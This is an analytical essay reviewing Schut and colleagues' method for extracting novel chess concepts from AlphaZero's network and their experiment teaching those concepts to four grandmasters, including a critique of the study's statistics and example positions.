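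The thesis also finds that a concept's direction can depend on where in the image the concept appears, which Schut demonstrated with stripes on one side of a picture. AlphaZero's layer 19 is also arranged by position, with 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so a sparse vector that uses only a few numbers is tied to a few squares. This is less of a problem at that depth, because a number at one square can reflect the whole board. But an idea that can arise on many squares, such as a strong knight outpost, might need many weights, which the L1 norm penalises.

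Finally, she found that carrying a concept's direction forward through the network to a later layer gives a different direction from the one researchers would find there directly. Vectors from layers 19 and 23 may therefore describe the same chess idea differently, or different ideas that apply to the same positions.

### One concept for each plan

Schut and colleagues' definition allows a plan to serve several concepts, but the optimisation finds one vector for each plan. Good chess moves often have several purposes. In another of the study's puzzles, AlphaZero plays its queen to d2, and a grandmaster commented that the move keeps Black's knight out of e4, protects White's pawn on f4, and places the queen better for a later advance of the b-pawn.

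In the two-number example, suppose the first number measures space, the second measures king safety, and the chosen line is better by 1 in both. With a margin of 1, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all satisfy the constraint and have a norm of 1, so the optimisation has no basis for choosing between space, king safety and a mixture of the two.

A second rejected line can break the tie. If it gives White as much space as the chosen line but a less safe king, the difference is (0, 1), and the only solution left with a norm of 1 is (0, 1), which stands for king safety. Schut and colleagues use several rejected lines partly because they expect this to make a vector less likely to mix unrelated features. But if two goals rise and fall together in every line that AlphaZero examined, adding rejected lines won't separate them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation in their conclusion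 and leave open how several concepts might combine to shape a single plan.

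## How a concept is tested for novelty and teachability

A vector that fits the search tree of a single position is easy to find and usually meaningless, so Schut and colleagues put much of their effort into filtering vectors out. They looked for concepts only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They dropped vectors that failed a teaching test on a weaker copy of the program, then those that fitted AlphaZero's games no better than human games. Of every thousand candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those also passed the comparison with human games.

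### Positions where two versions disagree

The two versions come from AlphaZero's training and are 75 Elo points apart. The researchers went through games that AlphaZero had played and kept a position only if the two policy heads ranked different moves first. In the preprint they report 3,974 positions from 1,308 games, about three per game. They reason that if the weaker version doesn't yet rank a move first, the stronger one must have learned something late in training, and that what is learned late tends to be complicated. They compare this filtering to contrastive decoding, a technique for language models that favours words to which a strong model assigns a much higher probability than a weak one does.

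The stronger version's reported expected score of 0.68 would require a lead of about 131 Elo points. The filter works with either gap because it only needs two versions of slightly different strength.

Two versions can also disagree arbitrarily. McGrath and colleagues found that separately trained networks strongly preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez, though neither reply is clearly better. Two checkpoints could differ in the same way. The later requirement of a clear gap between the chosen and rejected lines removes some of these cases, but not all, because the rejected line need not begin with the weaker version's preferred move.

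The weaker version is also far stronger than any human. Suppose that AlphaZero learned an idea no person has, after it had overtaken the best players but well before it gained the last 75 points. Both versions would have the idea and would mostly agree on the moves that follow from it, so the filter would tend to miss it. Conversely, an idea that AlphaZero learned late may be an old one for chess players, since the program and people did not learn everything in the same order. Schut and colleagues accept this last point. They use the filter to find complex concepts and a separate test for whether people already have them.

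### Finding examples of a concept

Before they can teach a concept, the researchers need positions that illustrate it, called prototypes. A position is a prototype if its chosen line scores at least as high on the concept vector as a rejected line at every depth, which is the same condition used to find the vector.

Some positions would count as prototypes even for a meaningless vector. If every comparison were a coin toss, a position would pass all five with a probability of 1 in 32, so about 124 positions in a collection of 3,974 would qualify. With ten comparisons, about four still would. The true numbers would be higher, because neighbouring positions in a line look alike and the comparisons are therefore not independent. A position can also pass trivially when the vector is sparse, because each inequality holds as 0 ≥ 0 if the few numbers that the vector uses are zero on both lines.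 A list of prototypes is therefore weak evidence that they have anything in common, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the teaching test.

### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. An untrained network would not do, because a few puzzles can't teach the whole game, and a late checkpoint would already play the right moves. For each concept the researchers choose the latest checkpoint that agrees with the finished network on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They measure agreement as

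overlap(πₛ, πₜ) = (1/|X|) Σᵢ **1**[argmax πₛ(xᵢ) = argmax πₜ(xᵢ)]

Here πₛ and πₜ are the policies of the student and the teacher, X is a set of test positions, and the bracket equals 1 when both policies rank the same move first.

The researchers then divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjust the student by gradient descent to reduce

loss(πₛ) = Σᵢ KL(πₜ(xᵢ), πₛ(xᵢ))

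over the training positions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single position it is the sum, over all moves a, of πₜ(a) · log(πₜ(a)/πₛ(a)). It is zero only when the student gives every move the same probability as the teacher does. In this invented example, a position has three legal moves:

| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Loss |
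|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Student before training | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| Student partway through | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Student later | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The loss falls at each step, but the overlap changes only once, when move A overtakes move B. A student can therefore get much closer to the teacher before the researchers' measure changes.

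In these formulas the teacher is AlphaZero's policy head, without the search. The concept vector came from the lines of a search, but the student sees none of them and learns only to copy the fully trained network's policy output for each position. If AlphaZero finds a plan only by searching, and its policy head still favours another move, this training would teach the student the wrong move.

Any lessons from a stronger player might improve a weak student. To separate this general effect from the effect of the concept, Schut and colleagues also taught a student with random positions from AlphaZero's games, chosen so that they too contained meaningful plans. They preferred these to human games because AlphaZero's play is better and closer to what the network normally trains on. They compared four settings:

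| The student learns from | The researchers test it on |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | Unseen prototypes of the concept |
| Prototypes of the concept | Random positions |
| Random positions | Unseen prototypes of the concept |
| Random positions | Random positions |

The plotted curves show a student from 16,000 training iterations. Students that learned from prototypes improved more on both kinds of test than students that learned from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched AlphaZero's moves on the concept's test positions as often as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. That comparison covers only the concept's positions, so it doesn't mean the student became as strong overall as a checkpoint from iteration 250,000.

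This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. In the PNAS version, Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the 20 per cent limit on the student's initial agreement. Its main text doesn't state how much a student had to improve for a concept to pass, so it is unclear how many concepts failed because a student learned nothing from them and how many because they had no suitable student.

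### How much the teaching test establishes

The curves address the concern that a vector might only track whether AlphaZero is doing well, because they show more learning from the prototypes than from random positions.

It is harder to explain why students that studied prototypes also became better at random positions than students that had studied random positions. If a concept were a narrow unit of knowledge, studying it should help mainly where it applies. The prototypes may simply be more instructive, for instance because one move is clearly best. This is plausible for a very weak student. In the separate training runs that McGrath and colleagues examined, the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and almost any clear lesson would have helped it. To show that a student had learned one particular concept, the researchers could have tested it on the prototypes of a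 different concept, but none of the four settings does this.

The random split ensures that no position is in both the training and test prototypes, but positions in the two sets may come from the same game, so a student could practise on one position and meet a close relative in the test. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess, so the test positions also come from the same kind of chess as the training positions. The paper examines a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and a rating of 2750 in standard chess. Its rating falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. AlphaZero may not have this weakness, but a concept that a network could apply only in familiar set-ups would still pass the teaching test.

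A student might also overuse a concept by playing the characteristic move where it no longer works. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests for a similar problem in language models' explanations of why a chess engine prefers one move to another. The model saw four positions that followed from the better move and four from the worse one, then wrote its explanation as a short program that returns true or false for a position. Press and Golubev tried this rule on 24 unseen positions. Eight followed from the better move, eight from the worse one, and eight were "nearby negatives", in which play starts with the better move but the side with the advantage later makes a mistake and loses it. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one case, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated good positions from bad ones but also returned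 true on a nearby negative, where the advantage was gone.

When the models answered directly, their average scores ranged from 3 to 17 per cent. One rule, which required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook, fitted the examples the model had seen, but it also held on all eight nearby negatives and scored zero. Press and Golubev raised the averages to between 17 and 30 per cent by first having each model build up a stock of rules, tested on 200,000 positions. Scores are only loosely related to what people find convincing. Fifteen titled players made 232 choices between pairs of explanations and picked the higher-scoring one 61 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 50 to 72).

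Schut and colleagues use something like near misses when they extract a vector, because they contrast the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it. But they give the student no near misses in the teaching test. The results on random positions are weak evidence that the student didn't apply the plan everywhere, since doing so should have made it worse on them, and it improved. A stricter test would alter each prototype slightly so that the plan fails, then check whether the student still plays it.

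Even a strict test of this kind would only measure what a neural network can learn, and Schut and colleagues warn in their preprint that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people. The student is an earlier version of the teacher network, with the same layers and many of the same directions already partly formed. It learns through small adjustments to millions of parameters over 50 passes, whereas people study a few examples and look for the idea behind them. A network might learn a pattern of many faint regularities that no player could hold in mind. A player might also learn an idea from a single well-chosen line that the student would miss because it is trained only on move probabilities.

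The teaching test may also remove the concepts that people would find strangest. Some ideas make sense only to a student that already understands many others. A checkpoint that agrees with AlphaZero on less than a fifth of the positions probably lacks that background, and a short course of puzzles wouldn't supply it. This hardly matters for an experiment with grandmasters, because the researchers wanted concepts that someone could learn. Many of the removed vectors were probably meaningless anyway, given how easily one search tree yields a vector. But the 97.6 per cent removed also includes real ideas that were too hard for the student, so it gives no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

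### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

A weak checkpoint can learn many concepts that club players already know. To look for concepts that are new to people, Schut and colleagues used grandmaster games as a stand-in for human knowledge. They ran 17,184 positions from these games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they stacked the latent representations into two matrices, one for each set of positions, with one row per position.

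They then compared the ranks of the matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions that its rows span. If each position were a dot on a sheet of paper, the rank would be 1 when all the dots lay on one line through the origin and 2 when they spread in two directions. Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They used more positions than any layer has dimensions, so the number of positions could not limit the rank.

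| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games at layer 19, about 5 per cent, and 227 more at layer 23, so the researchers searched for new concepts in those two layers. At layer 19, at least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's set must lie outside the human one. Human games may also contain directions that AlphaZero's games lack, which comparing the two totals doesn't reveal.

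AlphaZero's games might contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues answer that more varied positions should also raise the rank of the input, which is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But the rank of the input can miss variety in how pieces are combined. Suppose the input records only whether White has a knight on f5 and whether Black has a pawn on h6. One set of games contains a position with only the knight, (1, 0), and one with only the pawn, (0, 1). A second set contains these two positions and one with both pieces, (1, 1). Both sets have rank 2. If a later layer adds a third number that is 1 only when both pieces are present, the second set becomes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which has rank 3, while the first set still has rank 2. The extra combination of pieces explains the higher rank without any new concept.

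### The novelty score

To test individual concepts, the researchers try to rebuild each vector from the two sets of games. They use the singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds perpendicular directions in a set of data and ranks them by how much of the data each accounts for. They take the first k directions from the human games, **u**ᵢʰ, and the first k from AlphaZero's games, **u**ᵢᵃ, and find the closest copy of the vector **v** that each set can make. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

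novelty(**v**) = min_β ‖**v** − Σᵢ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σᵢ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

Both sums run from 1 to k, and β and γ are weights that linear regression finds. (In the PNAS version, Schut and colleagues take the directions from the matrix U of the decomposition Z = UΣVᵀ. With one position in each row, the directions of the right length are those in V.)

Suppose k is 1, the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). For the vector (0.8, 0.6) from the extraction example, the closest approximation along the human direction is (0.8, 0), which leaves an error of 0.6², or 0.36. AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of about 0.08, so the score is 0.28 and the concept counts as novel. The vector (0.5, 0) lies along the human direction, so its human error is 0. Its AlphaZero error is 0.16, which gives a score of −0.16.

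Setting k to the full rank would favour AlphaZero's larger set of directions, so the researchers tried a range of values. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every value of k. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test.

### What the novelty score compares

Both sets of latent representations come from AlphaZero's network. Those computed from a grandmaster's games show how AlphaZero represents the positions the grandmaster reached, not what the grandmaster was thinking. The novelty score therefore compares two collections of positions, and it can overestimate or underestimate human knowledge.

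Every strong player learns to checkmate with a bishop and a knight, but few master games reach that ending. A direction for it would barely show among the main directions of human games, and if AlphaZero's games reached the ending more often, the score could count a textbook technique as novel. The opposite error is possible when a grandmaster reaches a position that contains a superhuman idea but overlooks it. AlphaZero's network may still represent the idea when it evaluates the position, and the idea then enters the human set although no human noticed it.

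The novelty score also depends on how the directions are ranked. For small k, it measures whether a concept lies along the most prominent directions in AlphaZero's games or in human games. A concept could lie wholly within the span of human games and still pass because it is more prominent in AlphaZero's. Passing therefore means that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's positions than of grandmasters', and people may already know it.

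The comparison also favours AlphaZero's games, because the researchers extracted the vectors from positions in those games. Nearly three quarters of the concepts passed, and some might have passed for this reason alone. Concepts that people certainly have, such as material or king safety, would provide a control. If many of them also passed, passing would be little evidence that a concept is new. In the main text of the PNAS version, the researchers plot scores only for 120 of the concepts they discovered. Outsiders can't run the control because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They could try it on the open-source Leela Chess Zero, using the code for finding and analysing similar concepts released with *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*.

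Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because the alternatives are subjective. Any complex concept is likely to resemble a known one, such as a sacrifice for long-term compensation, but it may still be new in the particular arrangements of pieces where it applies. Describing the concept in words also makes it look familiar, because the words already exist. These are good reasons to distrust a panel's judgment of a one-sentence summary. But the numerical measure compares positions and doesn't measure what people know. A measure based on a network trained to predict strong players' moves would come closer, because the network's latent representations would depend on how people choose moves.

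### Linking new concepts to named ones

The concepts that pass are still lists of numbers without names. To get an idea of their meaning, the researchers fitted a graph that connects the new vectors with vectors for Stockfish's concepts and the themes of the strategic test suite. Each edge has a direction and a weight that depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

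For one new concept, the graph has a positive edge from the concept to White's space and a negative edge from White's space to the concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the plan gains space, which is easier when White starts with little. The graph also has positive edges both ways between the concept and recapturing, and they suggest that the plan wins material back a few moves later. Both explanations make chess sense, but they were proposed after the edges were known. If the edge from space had been positive, one could have said that a side with space finds it easier to gain more.

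The preprint's appendix includes a test of the graph and gives its density as 29 per cent of the possible edges. A link by itself therefore means little, because two concepts picked at random would have at least one edge between them about half the time if edges in the two directions were independent. The sign and size of the weights are more informative. An edge is also unreliable if the concept labels at its ends are inaccurate, and testing the edges can't correct the labels. The vectors for Stockfish's concepts were the least accurate of those tested, so the "space" vector only roughly approximates what Stockfish 8 counted as space.

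## The experiment with four grandmasters

The filters left concepts that a weak copy of AlphaZero could learn and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Neither filter involved people, so Schut and colleagues tested four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, on 13 of the concepts. The researchers counted how often each player found AlphaZero's move before and after studying its solutions.

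### The players

The preprint's acknowledgements name Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues describe all four as former or current world champions, which is true if the women's and blitz titles count. Kramnik formerly held the main title, Hou was women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave has won the world championship in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes per game. Gukesh won the main title in December 2024, after the experiment but before PNAS published the paper.

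The researchers published the scores without names and have not released the individual answers for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which score belongs to which player.

Schut and colleagues had a theoretical reason for choosing such strong players. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. If a concept lies just beyond what humanity knows about chess, the best players are the most likely to be able to learn it. Testing club players would also have revealed less about new knowledge, because a club player who improved might only have picked up something every grandmaster already knows. The drawback is that the sample was very small.

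At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's play well. He co-authored the study by McGrath and colleagues and had worked with members of the same team on using AlphaZero to explore altered rules of chess. This familiarity could have made the first puzzles easier or the lessons quicker to absorb, and because the scores are anonymous, there is no way to correct for it.

### Three phases

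Each puzzle in this study was a position with a best move to find. The players worked at home, and for each puzzle they gave a move and wrote down their thinking in their own words.

In the first phase, the grandmasters had two hours to work on a set of new puzzles, four for each concept. Three players had three concepts each, or 12 puzzles, and the fourth had four concepts, or 16 puzzles. In the second phase, they had one hour to go through the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's main line and a few relevant variations beside each one. In the third phase, they had two hours to work on new puzzles on the same concepts.

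This comes to about ten minutes for each new puzzle and five for each solution, or somewhat less for the player with four concepts. Schut and colleagues say that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but they count the first set twice, so each saw 24 to 32 different positions.

All the puzzles were prototypes of concepts that had passed both filters. The researchers screened these positions further before sending them out, and randomly assigned them to the first or last phase.

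Schut and colleagues did not explain the concepts to the players because they had no reliable way to put a vector into words, and a bad explanation could have hindered learning. They point out that chess trainers also teach with sets of puzzles on one theme. But trainers usually name the theme, while the grandmasters saw no labels and had to work out for themselves which puzzles belonged together. There are 5,775 ways to sort twelve puzzles into three groups of four. A player could study all the solutions carefully and get a general impression of how AlphaZero plays without separating the three ideas.

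Each player worked on a different set of concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one player. The researchers had little of the players' time and could not know beforehand which concepts people would be able to learn, so they preferred to try many.

### What counted as a correct answer

An answer counted as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move. According to the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues also read the written comments and marked a right move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

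The second part of the rule makes the test more demanding, since a player gets no credit for a lucky guess or for playing the strange-looking move only because AlphaZero often plays such moves. It also makes the score depend on judgment, because someone has to decide whether a few sentences of commentary show the right idea. A marker who knew that an answer came from the last phase might read it more generously. The main text of the PNAS version doesn't say who marked the answers or whether they knew which phase each answer came from.

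The first part grades the grandmasters' moves against AlphaZero's. This is reasonable where AlphaZero's move is clearly best, but less so where two moves are about equally good, like the two replies to the Ruy Lopez, because a grandmaster who finds the other good move gets no credit. The score is also all or nothing, so a move that gives up almost none of the advantage counts the same as a blunder.

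### The scores

The preprint gives percentages, and the PNAS version gives the number of puzzles solved. The last row of the table is simple addition.

| Player | First phase | Last phase | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

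The two versions of the paper differ slightly on the fourth player's final score. The PNAS version gives it as 7 of 15 puzzles, which would be 47 per cent and a gain of 9 points, but prints a gain of 6 points next to the counts. That gain and the preprint's final score of 44 per cent both fit 7 of 16. Either one puzzle dropped out of the last phase or the 15 is a misprint. The discrepancy matters little, since the player solved one more puzzle than before in either case.

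Before any teaching (the first column), the players solved a quarter of the puzzles, and the scoring rule required an acceptable reason as well as the right move. Three of the four players could sometimes solve puzzles built on concepts that supposedly only machines knew. A familiar idea may have led to the same move in those positions, or the concepts may have been less foreign to human players than the novelty score suggested.

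### What four players can establish

All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of this would be 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. That is the lowest figure the sign test can give with four people, so the study could not have met the usual 5 per cent standard with this test, however much the players improved.

Counting puzzles instead of players uses more of the information. The share of puzzles solved rose by 22 percentage points (standard 95 per cent confidence interval about 4 to 40), and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. But the first player accounted for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved. Without that player, the totals rise from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time.

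Schut and colleagues calculate that scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which agrees with the table (11 divided by 13). They give a standard error of 0.12 and call the result statistically significant.

The standard error is too small if it was calculated in the usual way. The scores are whole numbers of puzzles, and the smallest spread of changes that fits the published figures has scores rising by two puzzles on five concepts, rising by one on three, staying the same on three and falling by one on two. These changes have a standard deviation of 1.14, so the standard error should be at least 0.32, the result of dividing by the square root of 13.

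With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is still 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would normally count as significant. It might not be significant if the scores on a few concepts changed by three or four puzzles, and the PNAS paper's main text doesn't list the change for each concept. The calculation also treats the concepts as 13 separate trials, although they come from only four people. A player who was more alert in the last phase would have improved on three or four concepts at once.

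In their PNAS paper, Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study. This is more cautious than calling the result "statistically significant".

### Did the players learn the concepts?

Even if the gain is real, something other than the concepts could have caused it. The puzzles in the last phase may have been easier, for example. The random split was meant to prevent this, and for the total it mostly does. If the players had learned nothing, and each would have solved the same puzzles whenever they came up, a random split would have put 24 or more of the 37 solved puzzles in the last phase only about 2 per cent of the time.

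For a single concept, luck in how the positions were split between phases is a much better explanation. The PNAS paper offers one player's improvement from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 as evidence that people can learn a particular concept. If the player could always have solved exactly two of the eight positions, a random split would put both in the last phase 21 per cent of the time. Across 13 concepts, one would expect a few such results even if nobody learned anything.

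Random allocation balances the puzzles across phases, but it doesn't account for changes in the players, who had been working for three hours by the last phase. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, because in the first phase they had to guess what sort of answer the researchers wanted, and by the last they had seen a dozen or more solutions. The grandmasters had solved chess puzzles since childhood, so this practice probably matters less than what they learned about AlphaZero from the solutions.

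The grandmasters may have learned which kind of move AlphaZero prefers without understanding why those moves work. Suppose a player narrows every position down to three sensible moves, and AlphaZero's choice is always one of them but never the most natural. A player who always picks the natural move scores zero. If, after studying the solutions, the player instead picks one of the other two at random, the expected score rises to 50 per cent. Marking down wrong reasoning limits this effect, but a grandmaster who has settled on a move can usually find a plausible reason for it.

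Schut and colleagues accept that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players look for hidden ideas all the time and are arguably harder to influence in this way than weaker players. This is a fair point about finding ideas, but it's less convincing about choosing between them. A grandmaster may see an unusual move and reject it because it breaks a rule that has served well for twenty years. An hour with AlphaZero's solutions might make the same player take such moves more seriously.

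That would also be a kind of learning, and it fits the researchers' suggestion that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in their prior beliefs about which ideas apply to a position. But the lesson would be general, such as "material matters less than you think", and the player could learn it from any collection of AlphaZero's best moves. The study's claim is that the players learned the specific concepts behind their puzzles.

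The priming could also have hurt the grandmasters' results. Schut and colleagues list overthinking among the factors that may have affected the scores. A player who now expects a surprise in every position may reject a simple good move. If this happened often, the scores understate how much the grandmasters learned.

The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* attributes most of the grandmasters' misses to weaker calculation and expresses doubt that they learned much about the concepts. Poor calculation could well account for the low scores in the first phase, but it doesn't explain the rise, because nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour. If calculation was the obstacle, the players most likely improved because they began to calculate moves they had previously dismissed, which again points to a general lesson.

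### The missing control group

A control group could separate these explanations. Its players would spend an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to ordinary positions from its games that share no concept, and then take the same final test. Practice, priming and familiarity with AlphaZero's style of play would help both groups about equally, so any extra gain in the first group would have to come from the concepts.

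Schut and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the student network but not for people. The PNAS version, published seventeen months after the preprint, still has no control group of players.

Even with only four players, the researchers could have tested whether each player had learned specific concepts or only absorbed AlphaZero's style. Each player worked on a different set of concepts, so the researchers could have added some puzzles from another player's set to both tests. Greater improvement on the puzzles for the player's own concepts would suggest that the player had learned those concepts. The extra puzzles would have taken more of the players' time or reduced the number of concepts, and the researchers chose to cover as many concepts as they could.

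The study also included no later test. The players attempted the last set of puzzles soon after studying the solutions, and an idea is much easier to recognise just after seeing it than three months later. Chess trainers repeat themes for this reason. For a concept to become part of a grandmaster's knowledge, the player would have to notice it during a game, with the clock running and no hint that the position was special.

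The experiment measured the grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero on a few dozen selected positions, and no one measured the effect on their tournament play. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, the LessWrong summary, claims that grandmasters can improve their own play by watching AlphaZero use the concepts. This may be true, but the experiment did not test it.

It would be very hard to measure the grandmasters' improvement better with tournament results. A lead of ten Elo points adds about 0.014 points per game. If 60 per cent of games are draws, detecting such a gain reliably would take nearly 4,000 games, even if the player's earlier strength were known exactly. A leading player would need decades to play that many serious games, and would learn many other things in the meantime. A puzzle test is the only realistic option, which makes its controls especially important.

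### Follow-up work

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment as of October 2026. Researchers have used the method for finding concepts more than the teaching method. For example, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* applies the concept-finding method to Leela Chess Zero, but only to interpret the program.

Some later work comes closer to teaching because it tries to provide verbal explanations, which the grandmasters didn't get. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a system that writes chess commentary using concept vectors extracted from a strong chess model. The concepts are familiar ones from Stockfish 8. Expert players judged the comments, but the paper did not test whether anyone learns from them, which it leaves to a future study with novices. If such commentary could be extended to unnamed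 concepts, researchers could directly compare players who saw only AlphaZero's lines with players who also got an explanation. The commentary would still have to describe a new concept in existing words, a difficulty that Schut and colleagues avoided.

Schut and colleagues suggest another improvement: letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it answers. In the experiment, players got a fixed selection of lines. A grandmaster who preferred another move, and didn't find its refutation in those lines, couldn't test it to see what was wrong, which is probably what a strong player most wants to know. AlphaZero's reply would also help show whether the player had misjudged the idea or miscalculated the line.

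Teaching four grandmasters is also different from adding to what chess players in general know. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) cites the grandmaster study as a case of people applying what a machine found. It proposes that such a discovery lasts only if it is hard for people to find on their own, they can learn it, and it gives them a clear advantage. Strategies that met these conditions survived being passed on, both in a laboratory experiment where participants learned from one another and in a computer simulation.

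The grandmasters' low scores in the first phase are some evidence for the first condition, and their improvement is weaker evidence for the second. There is no evidence from the players' own games about the third. A strong player might understand one of AlphaZero's plans perfectly and still be right not to play it, because the plan only works if the player finds the next eight moves as accurately as AlphaZero does.

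Another group could properly repeat the experiment without access to AlphaZero, because the researchers published all the prototypes from the human experiment with the PNAS paper. The group could give these positions to new players, then have half of them study the matching solutions and the other half study unrelated ones. The players would have to be strong and not have seen the puzzles, which have been public for some time.

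The number of players this would take depends on how much of the gain came from practice and priming. Suppose these alone would raise a control group's score from 25 to 36 per cent, half of the observed improvement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the remaining difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group would have to attempt about 310 test puzzles, which would take 26 players at twelve puzzles each. If practice and priming had no effect, six players per group would be enough. Both figures assume that the players are of similar strength, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. A study of this size could not be limited to world champions, but there are many hundreds of active grandmasters.

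## The extracted concepts on the chessboard

The positions in the experiment show what the grandmasters found hard, which the scores don't, and Schut and colleagues describe some of these positions move by move. In each one, AlphaZero may have had an idea that the player lacked, or the player may have known the idea too but given it less weight.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In the first position, White is about to make the ninth move. Black has knights on d4 and f6, and a bishop behind the f6 knight on g7. The grandmaster played 9.Be3, which brings a new piece into the game and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black chases the bishop with 9...h6, and it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

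White has now spent two moves on a journey that takes one, but Black has spent a move on the pawn, so neither side has lost time. The only difference is that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7. AlphaZero's line then continues:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (the bishop's retreat to e3) | Castles, so the king stands on g8 |
| 11 | Knight takes the knight on d4 | Pawn takes the knight |
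| 12 | Queen takes that pawn | Knight jumps from f6 to g4, so the bishop on g7 now attacks the queen |
| 13 | Pawn takes the knight on g4 | Bishop takes the queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes that bishop on d4 | |

White could move the queen to safety on move 13 but takes the knight instead. Over the whole line, White loses a queen and a knight, worth 12 points, and Black loses two knights, a bishop and a pawn, worth 10. Schut and colleagues note that queen sacrifices are usually tactical, meaning they win something back at once. Here White keeps developing pieces instead.

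Whether this works depends on the position of Black's h-pawn. The king would protect it on h7 but can't reach it on h6, and the bishop that guarded it from g7 has just left the board. White's capture on g4 moved White's own pawn off the h-file, so a white rook can attack h6 from the front. White's remaining bishop, on d4, points at g7 and h8, the squares beside Black's king. Schut and colleagues say that White is better with the pawn on h6 and lost without it.

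Black can avoid the queen sacrifice, but the pawn on h6 still helps White. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* explains that after the immediate 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push the f-pawn to f5, with a good position. With the h-pawn on h6, that push is weaker because it leaves no pawn guarding g6.

A club player can follow all of this in ordinary chess terms. The hard part is judging the position after move 14, where White is two points down in material and has no immediate threat to win it back.

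### A pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king

The second position illustrates the same concept. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a quiet move, meaning one that neither captures anything nor gives check. One grandmaster listed several ordinary reasons for it, such as keeping Black's knight out of e4. The move also prepares a pawn advance to b4, in front of White's king on b1, a plan the same player called "not natural".

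In AlphaZero's line, Black puts both rooks on the h-file, and White gives up a pawn there. On move 26 White plays b4, offering one of the pawns that shelter the king. Black's queen takes it with check, the king moves to a1, and the queen retreats to a5. White gives up another pawn on f5, which draws away Black's e6 pawn, a defender of d5. White's queen moves to b2, on the file that the b4 sacrifice opened. A white knight captures on d5, and Black takes it. White then moves a rook from h3 to a3, attacking Black's queen, which has to move again, and White's bishop captures on a6.

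By then White has given up a knight and three pawns and has captured only on d5 and a6. Schut and colleagues judge White better because b4 gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. Players usually put material and their own king's safety first, and the plan gives up some of both.

The grandmaster who worked on this concept, the one whose score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles, missed both ideas.

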